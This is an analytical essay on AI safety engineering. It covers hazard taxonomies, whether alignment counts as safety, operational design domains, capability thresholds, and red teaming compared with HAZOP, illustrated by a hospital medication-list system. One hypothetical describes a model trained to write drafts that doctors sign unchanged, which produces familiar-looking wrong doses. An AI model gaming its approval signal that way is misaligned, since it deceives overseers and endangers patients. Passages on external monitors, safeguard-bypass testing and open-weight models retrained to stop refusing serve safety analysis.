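AI benchmarks also use the word "hazard". *AILuminate* (2025) introduces a test for general-purpose chatbots from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and its abstract names 12 hazard categories. Five cover violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex-related crime, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are hate, defamation, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law. The paper divides the categories into three groups and describes the physical hazards as "threats" and the others as "risks", so "hazard" has two meanings within a few lines. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, a guide to an earlier version, explains that MLCommons chose the word because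 the categories cover activities that are illegal in most countries and pose a significant risk. This explains why a topic is included but does not define a hazard.

Several of the benchmark's category names are no worse than "drowning hazard". According to MLCommons, the benchmark also has over 24,000 test prompts per language, half of them private for the official test, and criteria for judging the answers. An answer that breaks the criteria is an event that testers can observe and count, which partly meets ISO/IEC's requirement that safety requirements be verifiable.

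The test, however, doesn't cover who reads the chatbot's answer or what they do next. MLCommons could hardly have included that for a general-purpose chatbot, but the omission matters to a hospital relying on the result. The test prompts try to provoke dangerous or illegal answers, while a doctor asks for a medication list in good faith. A model could do well in all 12 categories and still give double the correct dose in that list. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons described the scope as hazards that come from users and hazards to users. That scope leaves out the patient, who doesn't use the model and isn't being attacked by someone who does.

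The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), a collection of risks from published frameworks, had passed 1,700 entries by December 2025. Leveson and Thomas suggest merging hazards when a list has more than about seven to ten, because people struggle to review a longer list or notice what is missing from it. The hospital's analysts couldn't work through 1,700 entries in a workshop, but they might well search the collection afterwards for something they had forgotten.

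### Before anyone has drawn a boundary

A company that trains a general-purpose model has probably never heard of the hospital, so it can't write a hazard about patients leaving two particular wards. But it can find out that the model gives good advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. "Bioweapons knowledge" may be as precise as the company can be at this point, and that is useful because the company could remove some of the relevant texts from the training data.

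Engineers also begin with general lists. Schnitzer and colleagues modelled their list on the European machinery directive, which has an annex of common machine hazards, and meant it as a starting point for analysing a specific application. ISO/IEC suggests that a product standard could include a similar annex. Even the Department of Defense, which defines a hazard as a condition, makes a "preliminary hazard list" its first analysis task, before the preliminary hazard analysis.

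AI researchers aren't wrong to define a hazard as a source of harm, since the standards bodies and the critics at York do the same. A better complaint is that many AI lists name hazards but leave out the analysis an engineer would do. The procedure in Guide 51 starts with the likely users, the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. The analyst then identifies hazards, and estimates and reduces the risks. ISO/IEC wants the resulting requirements to include figures where possible, such as a maximum stopping distance for a machine travelling at 20 km/h. An analyst who follows this procedure has to work out who will use the system and for what, however they define a hazard.

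An AI developer can define hazards as states of a system without knowing every customer. It can draw the boundary around its own service, as Carlucci and colleagues did around a company, and include the model, its filters and the checks on who may open an account. "Bioweapons knowledge" then becomes "the service gives working instructions for a pathogen to someone whom the developer has not vetted". The developer can invert that hazard into a requirement and test whether the service meets it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw different boundaries and identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to let others check the analysts' judgements.

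Safety engineers are also right to object to mixing the meanings of "hazard". Suppose the hospital's risk register lists "hallucination", "wrong drug on the list" and "fatal reaction" as three separate hazards. The first is a cause, the second is a state and the third is a harm, and all three may belong to the same accident. If they do, and the hospital estimates a risk for each and adds them up, it counts that accident three times.

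## Does aligning a model make the system around it safe?

Hendrycks and colleagues count alignment as one of their four areas of AI safety research, and Feakins and colleagues accept that a misspecified goal is a hazard. Khlaaf disagrees with both and argues that alignment is not part of safety.

### From intent to harm

The argument starts from three definitions. Value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values for as long as they operate. A system requirement states what a system must do to meet its stakeholders' intentions or needs. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings.

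Khlaaf treats value alignment as one kind of system requirement because people's intentions and needs express their values. But a system can meet its requirements, including alignment, and still do harm, which is why engineers write separate safety requirements. Khlaaf concludes that alignment does not adequately address safety, "nor should it be considered a subset of safety". A developer who confuses the two might show that a model does what people want and skip the risk assessment.

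Suppose the hospital asks for a one-page list of everything its doctors have prescribed, and the model writes exactly that. A patient on a blood thinner goes home, takes ibuprofen, and bleeds, because the two drugs together make bleeding more likely. The notes never mentioned ibuprofen, so the model didn't omit anything it was given. An analyst who had started from the bleeding patient might have required a printed warning on every list that includes a blood thinner.

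A developer could answer that people value preventing harm, so an aligned model would try to prevent it. Khlaaf replies that somebody must still assess the risks and oversee the system, however good the intentions behind it, because complex systems also cause harm that nobody foresaw. The hospital did not want its patients to bleed, but nobody had put a warning on the page.

### The people and institutions around the model

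In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) follows Leveson in arguing that safety is a property of people, institutions and machines working together, so nobody can build it into a model alone. One example is a police force that uses a model to predict crime. Researchers may adjust the model until its outputs pass a test for bias, but officers still decide whom to stop. If they already make too many arrests in certain neighbourhoods, they will probably continue, and those arrests become training data for the next model. An analyst who studied only the model would miss this loop.

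In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families ran up large debts and had to sell their homes or cars, and there were cases of suicide. Dobbe analyses the scandal using Leveson's four conditions for controlling a process. The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a working model of the process. The algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income, and neither the software nor the procedures around it accounted for the harm a false accusation does to a household. A suitable constraint would have ruled out condemning a family without a proper chance to appeal. A more accurate classifier would have reduced the number of false accusations without protecting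 the families who were still falsely accused.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the first edition of the Bengio report. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the users. It defines an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe argues that training on human feedback and similar methods can make a model more reliable, but that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather models are sometimes wrong, yet aircraft fly safely because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still be used to marginalise a group.

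Some engineers would class the second example as a security problem rather than a safety one. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, treats unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. The police example is better evidence for Dobbe's point because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since people can only set safety goals for a system in a particular context. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe prefers simpler models built for the purpose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong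 in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that choosing between them takes skill. O'Keefe's position is easier to defend, because engineers still inspect an aircraft's engines even though safety is a property of the whole aircraft.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

In the two-page position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) turn Dobbe's view into advice for designers. They place systems on a scale from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". They observe that as the share of AI grows, developers shift from using AI safely to trying to make the AI itself safe, and they consider this shift backwards. They argue that training a language model to suppress harmful outputs will always be imperfect, because the defects are individually rare but extremely numerous. They call aligning an opaque model "an intractable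 problem" and recommend treating the model as an untrusted black box, with something outside it checking it.

They take the contrast from *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), which shows how such a design could work in a car. AI runs the adaptive cruise control for a smoother ride, while radar and a few simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, the collision system brakes more often. That makes the car less reliable, but the car's safety no longer depends on the AI's behaviour.

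Winther and Fredriksen also describe how to add AI to a plant whose existing controller is responsible for safety. In each cycle, a monitor gives control to either the AI or the old controller. The engineers have to show that the monitor will hand over to the old controller before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover from there, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disrupt the old controller. They don't have to show anything about how the AI works inside, and the AI can keep learning.

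This works best where engineers can measure danger and have something safe to fall back on. Winther and Fredriksen limit their paper mainly to physical systems and leave out how people interact with the AI. The hospital's dose check fits their design because software can compare a number with a maximum. But no simple rule can detect that a draft has left out a drug the patient still needs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such outputs will often take more AI. They want the checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. The hospital would then depend on the checker pursuing the right goal, so it would still need some assurance about alignment.

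### When the model pursues the wrong goal

AI researchers define alignment differently, and Khlaaf's argument works better against some definitions than others. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gives a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it fails. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. "Knowingly" here covers any reason for the harm that lies in the system or its training and that the designers would not endorse. If the harm depends on facts nobody gave the system, as when it jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, DeepMind calls it a mistake. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a still broader "safety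 alignment", whose core question is how to prevent an AI system from causing harm.

These definitions lead to different conclusions in the ibuprofen case, but to the same conclusion about the model from the previous section, which its supplier trained to write drafts that doctors sign without changes.

| Definition | The patient takes ibuprofen, which the notes never mentioned | The model writes familiar-looking but wrong drafts to get signatures |
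|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Google DeepMind | A mistake | Misaligned |
| *Positive Alignment* | A harm that alignment should prevent | A harm that alignment should prevent |

Under the first two definitions, the model in the ibuprofen case is not misaligned, which supports Khlaaf's claim that harm can arise even when a system meets well-intentioned specifications. The broadest definition stipulates that alignment is a matter of safety, but, as Khlaaf insists, someone still has to find out what the harms are.

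The other case counts against the claim that alignment lies outside safety. The model writes wrong doses because it has the wrong goal, and if the hospital let it send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, no doctor could catch the errors. Khlaaf's own account of safety includes harm from "failures arising in an attempt to meet said intent", which describes this model well.

Khlaaf also switches between describing a system that meets its intent and one that meets its specification, although the difference is a main subject of alignment research. The supplier's model met its specification because doctors signed the drafts, but the hospital had wanted accurate lists. Engineers know this kind of failure well. Dobbe quotes Leveson's finding that nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. That finding supports Khlaaf's warning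 about systems that meet their specifications, but it also makes the gap between specification and intent a central safety problem. Habli considers this gap and the opacity of the models to be the two characteristics of AI that most challenge existing safety practice.

An ordinary requirement and a safety requirement can also have the same content. "Every dose on the list must match the current prescription" describes what the hospital wants from the software, and the hazard analysis in the previous section produced the same requirement by inverting a hazardous state.

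Other safety engineers draw the line less sharply than Khlaaf. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write that safety engineering traditionally focused on failures and implicitly assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Autonomous systems forced engineers to examine the intended function itself, an issue that the car industry "had perhaps overlooked". So engineers have made a version of the mistake that Khlaaf accuses AI researchers of making. McDermid and colleagues also sketch a safety case in which an argument about the whole system draws on a separate argument about the model. Evidence that the hospital's model aims for accuracy would belong in the model argument, while the system argument would also have to cover how carefully doctors read the drafts and what patients do at home.

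*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a paper by AI researchers, argues that even successfully aligned systems do not necessarily keep society safe, and that safety requires continual adaptation to how AI systems, people and institutions interact. The weaker form of Khlaaf's claim, that alignment is not enough for safety, is well supported, since the ibuprofen case can happen without any fault in the model. The stronger form, that alignment is not a safety matter, fails whenever a model's wrong goal injures someone.

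### Would an engineering definition leave too much out?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe the Engineering Conception, on which work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI. Some alignment research does not use those methods and so would not qualify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

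Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains what unites the field's typical research and whether it helps to reduce harm. In their view, the Engineering Conception does badly on both counts. It would exclude theoretical work on whether capable AI agents would tend to gather resources and power, philosophical work on what to align AI with, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. They argue that funders and policymakers who adopted it would neglect such work even where it reduced harm more than the alternatives. These funders and policymakers would also pay less attention to harms from autonomous AI agents, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini think have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

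The objection is strong against anyone who would define the field by its methods, but it is less clear that Dobbe would do so. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some writers only want to apply lessons from safety engineering to AI. Leveson's approach to engineering also covers more than they suggest. It includes regulators and laws in the system it analyses, so a licensing scheme could be one of its safety constraints. The theoretical work on power-seeking fits less easily, though a hazard analyst could use its conclusions.

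Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The difficulty with their Safety Conception is that funders need a way to estimate this, and hazard analysis is one of the better ones available. Their definition also includes bias, privacy and misinformation, which engineers have not usually counted as safety problems. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the meaning of safety in AI has widened in this way. They find both benefits and drawbacks but do not decide whether the change is progress.

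### Calling a model safe

David Manheim, an AI safety researcher, argues that whether or not alignment counts as safety, nobody can call a model safe, or even partly safe, without a standard to judge it against. Engineers can rate a metal rod for a certain load over a certain time and range of temperatures, and the rod fails if it bends too far under those conditions. Language models have no comparable specification of what they must not do or where people must not use them. Testers can look for known kinds of failure, but Manheim argues that a model released to the public without such a standard is unsafe.

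One reader objected that the rod is just as strong whether or not a standard exists. That is correct, but Manheim replied that his point was about what people claim and how confident they are. A model could be harmless in the hospital before anyone had defined "harmless", but the supplier would have no grounds for saying it was. "Our model is aligned with the hospital's values" has the same weakness, because the ibuprofen accident would neither confirm nor refute it. "No list that includes a blood thinner leaves the ward without a warning about ibuprofen" is a much narrower claim, but a nurse could check it in an afternoon.

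## Can risk be assessed without a specification and an operating context?

A general-purpose model comes without a stated use. Khlaaf argues that this makes the model's risk "intractable" to evaluate, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. The model that drafts medication lists can also write tenancy agreements and plan delivery routes, and an analyst would have to list the harms of these and many other uses.

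Context also changes which harms matter and how to prevent them. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. McDermid and colleagues also note that traditional engineers may require fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to break through AI models' safeguards have had success rates in the tens of percent. That looks far from acceptable, but they add that what is acceptable depends on what people use the model for.

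In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC* (2023), Khlaaf advised a US government agency that nobody can work out how much they need to trust a system without a clear account of its use.

### Aircraft, engines and generic vehicles

Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with type certification, the process by which an aviation authority approves a design. The applicant must show that a particular design meets specific airworthiness requirements, and cannot get a certificate for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore thinks it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first find a way to assess a general model for every conceivable task.

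The comparison leaves out engines. In the online US federal regulations (eCFR), *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* defines a "product" as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. The Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR Parts Applicable to Engines & Propellers* lists separate airworthiness standards for engines and propellers, along with rules for installing them in small aeroplanes, airliners and helicopters. An engine maker can therefore certify an engine separately from the aircraft that will carry it.

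A general-purpose model is more like an engine than a whole aircraft, but this comparison only partly supports assessing the model on its own. Engine standards are written for a known purpose, and under *§ 21.41* of the rules every type certificate includes operating limitations. An engine's certificate also doesn't establish whether the aircraft is safe. When a twin-engined aircraft flies routes far from any airport where it could land in an emergency, the authority approves a specific combination of aeroplane and engine. The same engine can be good enough for one route but not another, because the limit on in-flight shutdowns depends on the distance from such an airport. Across the fleet, engines should shut down no more than 0.05 times per 1,000 hours for routes up to two hours away, and generally no more than 0.01 times per 1,000 hours for routes beyond three hours.

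Car makers have a similar arrangement, the "safety element out of context", a part that engineers analyse before they know which vehicle will use it. A member of McDermid's group advised on one such part, an electric motor. The analysts had to consider every layout a car could have: a motor for every wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. They found this harder than analysing an actual design, and a language model could fit into a system in far more ways than a motor.

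### The first attempt, on a model that writes code

Khlaaf had already tried to assess a model with many uses. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) adapted MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, to analyse Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. All five authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

They began by testing what Codex could do, because a conventional risk assessment assumes that analysts already know a system's abilities and typical failures, and nobody knew these for Codex. Codex could handle relationships between two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It failed at programs in which several processes run at once, and it could not produce a large system from a high-level specification, such as the requirements for an aircraft.

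Next they listed the possible losses, because the standard severity categories did not cover everything a language model might cause. These were direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and "consequential error", which means misleading people or institutions in a way that damages someone's life, so a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating did not count.

They then scored each hazard with a hazard risk index, which combines a number for severity with a letter for likelihood. A hazard that is critical (2) and probable (B) scores 2B. The index also assigns a decision to every score:

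| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Accept after review |
| B Probable | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| C Occasional | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept |
| D Remote | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept |
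| E Improbable | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept |

The paper works through three hazards, scoring each before and after the proposed controls.

| Hazard | Before | Main controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| State actors or others use Codex to build safety-critical systems such as weapons | 1E | Limits on the rate of use and on generating nested functions | 3E |
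| Codex writes code with built-in bias, such as a program that allows for only two genders | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C |
| A programmer's code contains a bug, and Codex continues it with more bugs | 2B | Security analysis tools, targeted training | 2C |

Before the controls were applied, the last two hazards would have stopped operations. Afterwards, senior managers had to decide what to do about them. The first row is odd because the controls lower its severity from catastrophic to major but leave its likelihood unchanged. A limit on the rate of use should make it harder to build a weapon, but shouldn't make a finished weapon less deadly.

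A year later, Khlaaf criticised this framework for not explaining how to carry out the assessment across many applications. The framework named broad sources of hazards, such as "application", "system design" and "regulatory and legal oversight", but these were too general to lead an analyst systematically to particular hazards. Two teams starting from "application" could identify different hazards.

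### An operational design domain for AI

Khlaaf's remedy was the operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow. Khlaaf wrote the paper at the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, so the general models it discusses are GPT-3 and its contemporaries. It did not appear on the preprint server arXiv until June 2026.

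The paper divides an ODD for AI into five categories. The last column of this table is a short ODD for the hospital.

| Category | What it covers | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, with 17 examples from law to transport | Drafting medication lists for adults who leave two named wards |
| Users and agents | People who build, use or check the system, and people whose data it processes | A ward doctor checks and signs every draft; patients and family doctors rely on the list |
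| Vector | The part or interface through which harm can arise, such as data, source code or a screen | Notes from the hospital's own record system; the dose check; the printed list |
| Protected characteristics | Nineteen characteristics, including age, disability, language, pregnancy and race | A pharmacist writes the lists for pregnant patients, because some blood thinners can harm the baby |
| Assets | What the organisation must protect, such as data, money and staff | Patient records, the drug reference and the doctors' time |

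The category of users and agents is unusually detailed about the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to oversee an AI system. Khlaaf borrows a list of nine roles for this person and argues that a vague role hides risks. The hospital would have to decide whether the doctor signs the draft list to catch errors or mainly to take responsibility for it. To catch errors, the doctor needs enough time to compare the draft with the notes.

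To use the taxonomy, assessors choose an application and a level of detail, such as the whole product or its source code. They then go through every category and subcategory, including those that don't look risky, and ask what hazards could arise from their interaction. Taken literally, this means considering over 10,000 combinations of the listed roles, vectors, characteristics and assets for a single application, and the paper has no rule for choosing among them. In practice the categories would probably serve as prompts, rather like the guidewords in HAZOP.

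A car's ODD sets limits, such as a maximum speed, and designers can program the car to stop or hand over to the driver when it reaches one. Khlaaf's categories don't require anyone to specify such limits, so the hospital should add its own. For example, the software could refuse to print a list if the patient is under 18, the record system is unavailable or no doctor has signed.

### The worked examples

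Later in the paper, Khlaaf fills in a table for three hazards, with a column for each category. In the first, the training data for a skin cancer classifier under-represents some groups, and the classifier misses more cancers in people who are not white. In the second, an arithmetic error in a self-driving car's software replaces the speed limit with a value that isn't a number, and the car accelerates out of control. In the third, a worker who labels training data suffers mental distress from reading hateful material about their own gender identity. Filling in the columns makes analysts look beyond the model's answers, and a list of harmful outputs would have left out the worker. But the first two systems each perform a single task, so they show that the method can describe hazards in narrow applications without testing it on a general-purpose model.

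That table leaves out the scores, but a template in the appendix gives the skin cancer hazard a score of 2B, which would mean "stop and fix" under the 2022 rules. The template's columns for mitigations and for the score after mitigation are blank. Khlaaf also says that estimating likelihood is outside the paper's scope, so the B has no stated basis.

A one-letter difference in a risk score can change the decision. The 2022 paper rated biased outputs as probable before any controls (2B). Khlaaf's 2023 paper describes the same hazard in nearly the same words but rates it as occasional (2C), without mentioning controls. A score of 2B would stop operations, while 2C would let senior managers accept the risk.

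The hospital would also have to define its letters. Suppose it counts events over ten years and calls a hazard "occasional" if it expects between one and ten, and "remote" if it expects fewer than one but more than 0.01. The hazard is that a patient leaves with a dangerously wrong dose of a blood thinner on the list. Since this can kill, its severity is 1. Suppose the model writes 20 such drafts in ten years, the dose check stops nine in ten, and the doctors catch nine in ten of the rest:

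20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2

The score is 1D, so senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk. (The multiplication assumes that errors which get past the dose check are no harder for a doctor to spot.) Now suppose a third ward, with as many of these patients, starts using the software at night and hands out lists that no doctor has read:

20 × 0.1 = 2

The score is now 1C, and the hospital must stop. The model makes the same errors at the same rate, but the third ward is outside the operational design domain (ODD).

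### Dangers that come with the model

AI safety researchers can reply that some dangers hardly depend on the customer. If a model can guide someone through making a nerve agent, it is dangerous whether a hospital or a law firm pays for it. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* mainly for developers of general-purpose models, and secondarily for companies that build applications on them. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) makes a similar division, in which testers can study how severe a model's problems are before anyone knows how it will be used, but operational risk appears only when the model is used with real users, institutions and sensitive data.

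Developers try to contain the first kind of danger with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they plan stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's early framework set these thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The first version of Anthropic's policy tied each level to a set of protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

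The risk of some hazards can be assessed without a fixed use, because a single threshold test can cover any number of uses. If skilled testers try hard to get useful help with a nerve agent and fail, probably no customer will succeed. Khlaaf, one of the main critics of this kind of assessment, relied on the same reasoning with colleagues in 2022, when they rated the weapons hazard as improbable because Codex could not write the complex software involved.

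This reasoning works only while the model lacks the ability, because knowing that a model has passed a threshold isn't enough to work out how likely harm is. McDermid and colleagues add that the conclusion depends on the testers' skill, and they doubt how strong it can be when nobody fully understands the model. They suggest treating capability levels as what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", single failures with far-reaching consequences. The standard example is an engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines. Engineers could then analyse weapons capabilities separately, without treating them as ordinary hazards. But a threshold would not help with the blood thinner, because the danger there comes from a model doing an easy task badly.

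### What a threshold assumes

Capability thresholds include more context than their name suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists them under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The first concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second concerns novel weapons, and compares what a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do with what it could have done using the best models of 2023. A third applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, which describes a deployment as much as a model. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, although the scope of "internal deployment" is unclear.

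The safeguards Anthropic recommends to the industry refer to misuse through its products and theft of model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. In Khlaaf's terms, the thresholds and safeguards together cover users, vectors and assets. They amount to partial ODDs for a few extreme outcomes, a reasonable way to keep the analysis manageable.

Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI safety is not a model property* that information about pathogens is already online and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism safely and spreading it. Most questions a weapons maker would ask concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse nearly all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. Anthropic's thresholds partly answer the objection because they cover making and deploying a weapon as well as knowing about it, but it is still difficult to tell a weapons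 maker from a student.

Measurement is a weaker point, because Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. An engineer would be uneasy about a limit with no agreed method of measurement, even before asking who has the right to set it.

### People who ignore the operating domain

An ODD describes the use that designers intended, and someone planning a poisoning has no reason to stay within it. Hazard analysts can still consider such people, as the 2022 analysis did by including malicious state actors. But a control works only where somebody can enforce it. The hospital can program its software to withhold unsigned lists, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this monitoring a notable potential advantage of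 closed models, because they think identifying a malicious user from hundreds of requests is much easier than making the model judge each one correctly.

The developer loses that control when it releases a model's weights for anyone to download. It can publish an ODD or forbid certain uses in the licence, but it can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. Before release, it therefore has to assess the model in the worst context it can foresee, where the user has removed the filters and retrained the model to stop refusing.

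A hospital that downloads the same model can still write an ODD for its two wards, and it would need one even if the developer's tests for weapons had gone perfectly. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could make this easier by passing on the general ways their models go wrong, which engineers can then turn into specific questions. For example, AI models often do worse on data that differs from their training data. Designers moving a self-driving car from France to Germany would therefore ask whether the road signs differ, and whether they are large enough to recognise from the same distance. The hospital might ask whether its new record system gives doses per tablet or per day.

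## Can red teaming stand in for hazard analysis?

Before releasing a model, developers often ask skilled people to try to get harmful outputs from it, such as help with a weapon, hate speech or someone's private data. They call this red teaming. Khlaaf objects to the name and to the idea that red teaming can replace a hazard analysis.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" goes back to military exercises. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency took up the idea in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to imitate attackers to find weaknesses in classified computer systems.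 After the September 2001 attacks, the US armed forces also trained officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own side's plans.

Few AI researchers knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. A US presidential order on AI then mentioned red teaming eight times and described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues point out that the order did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, or what should happen to the findings.

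### What Khlaaf objects to

In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. A hospital might hire one to break into its record system, to learn whether anyone notices and how long it takes to shut the intruders out. In AI, Khlaaf writes, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. Such probing examines the harm a model might do to others, whereas security protects a system from attackers.

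Published accounts mostly support this description. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review in which every paper on AI red teams described exploiting an AI component, but none reported the earlier stages of a security exercise, such as scanning the system and analysing its vulnerabilities. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* nevertheless recommends treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of security red teaming, so that AI testers also examine the ordinary software around a model.

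Some AI red teaming is closer to the security meaning than Khlaaf allows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures how long its testers need to find a general way around a model's safeguards. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Resistance to attack is part of what a security red team assesses, but this measurement doesn't show whether anyone at the company would notice an attack.

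The objection about method matters more than the one about the name. Khlaaf thinks that what AI developers call red teaming is probably boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers give a system unusual or extreme inputs to see whether it fails. The hospital might try a patient with 40 prescriptions, or notes with a page missing. Engineers use such tests to verify that a system meets its requirements, but they need another method to work out what the safety requirements should be. Khlaaf and Myers West add that AI red teaming leaves out the context in which harm would occur, so its results cannot show that a system meets a safety requirement. They object to AI companies using red teaming in safety cases as a substitute for HAZOP and similar methods.

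But Khlaaf also says that stress testing may uncover unknown failure modes and potential hazards, so the disagreement is about whether the hazards testers happen to find are enough.

### One function, five guidewords

In HAZOP, analysts apply the same guidewords to every function of a system and record what they considered. In the method Khlaaf proposed in 2023, the actions needed to reduce each risk then become safety requirements, and analysts rescore the hazards until no unacceptable risk remains.

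The hospital could apply HAZOP to a step that happens before the model writes anything. When a doctor asks for a draft, the software fetches the patient's current prescriptions from the record system and passes them to the model. The guideword "late" covers timing errors.

| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible cause | What could happen to the patient | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No prescriptions reach the model | The record system is down | The model relies on old notes, and the patient takes a drug that doctors have stopped | The software shall not produce a draft without the current prescriptions |
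| More | Prescriptions from an earlier admission arrive as well | The search covers all dates | The patient takes two doses of a blood thinner and bleeds | The software shall pass on active prescriptions only |
| Less | Only the first 30 prescriptions arrive | The connection has a size limit | The list leaves out the blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke | The software shall check that every active prescription has arrived |
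| Late | A doctor changes a dose after the software has fetched it | A blood test result comes back in the afternoon | The patient goes home on the old dose | The software shall withdraw a draft if a prescription changes |
| Other than | Another patient's prescriptions arrive | Two patients have the same name | The patient takes a stranger's drugs | The software shall check that the patient number matches |

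If the system has six functions, five guidewords give 30 combinations to work through.

Now suppose that three testers spend two days red teaming the same model. They invent patients, type their notes and prescriptions straight into the model, and read the drafts. Part of their log might look like this:

| Test | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The notes mention an old dose as well as the current one | The draft gives the old dose | 3 of 20 drafts |
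| The notes mention high blood pressure but no treatment for it | The draft adds a blood pressure drug that no doctor prescribed | 2 of 20 drafts |
| A nurse's note describes the patient as "difficult" | The word appears on the patient's list | 6 of 20 drafts |
| The patient has 40 prescriptions | The draft lists them all | 20 of 20 drafts |

Only the problem with old doses appears in both tables. The testers couldn't have found the late change or the mix-up between patients, because they gave the model complete and correct information. The model handled the 40 prescriptions they tried, but in the live system only 30 would have reached it. These faults are in the software around the model, so a better model wouldn't fix them.

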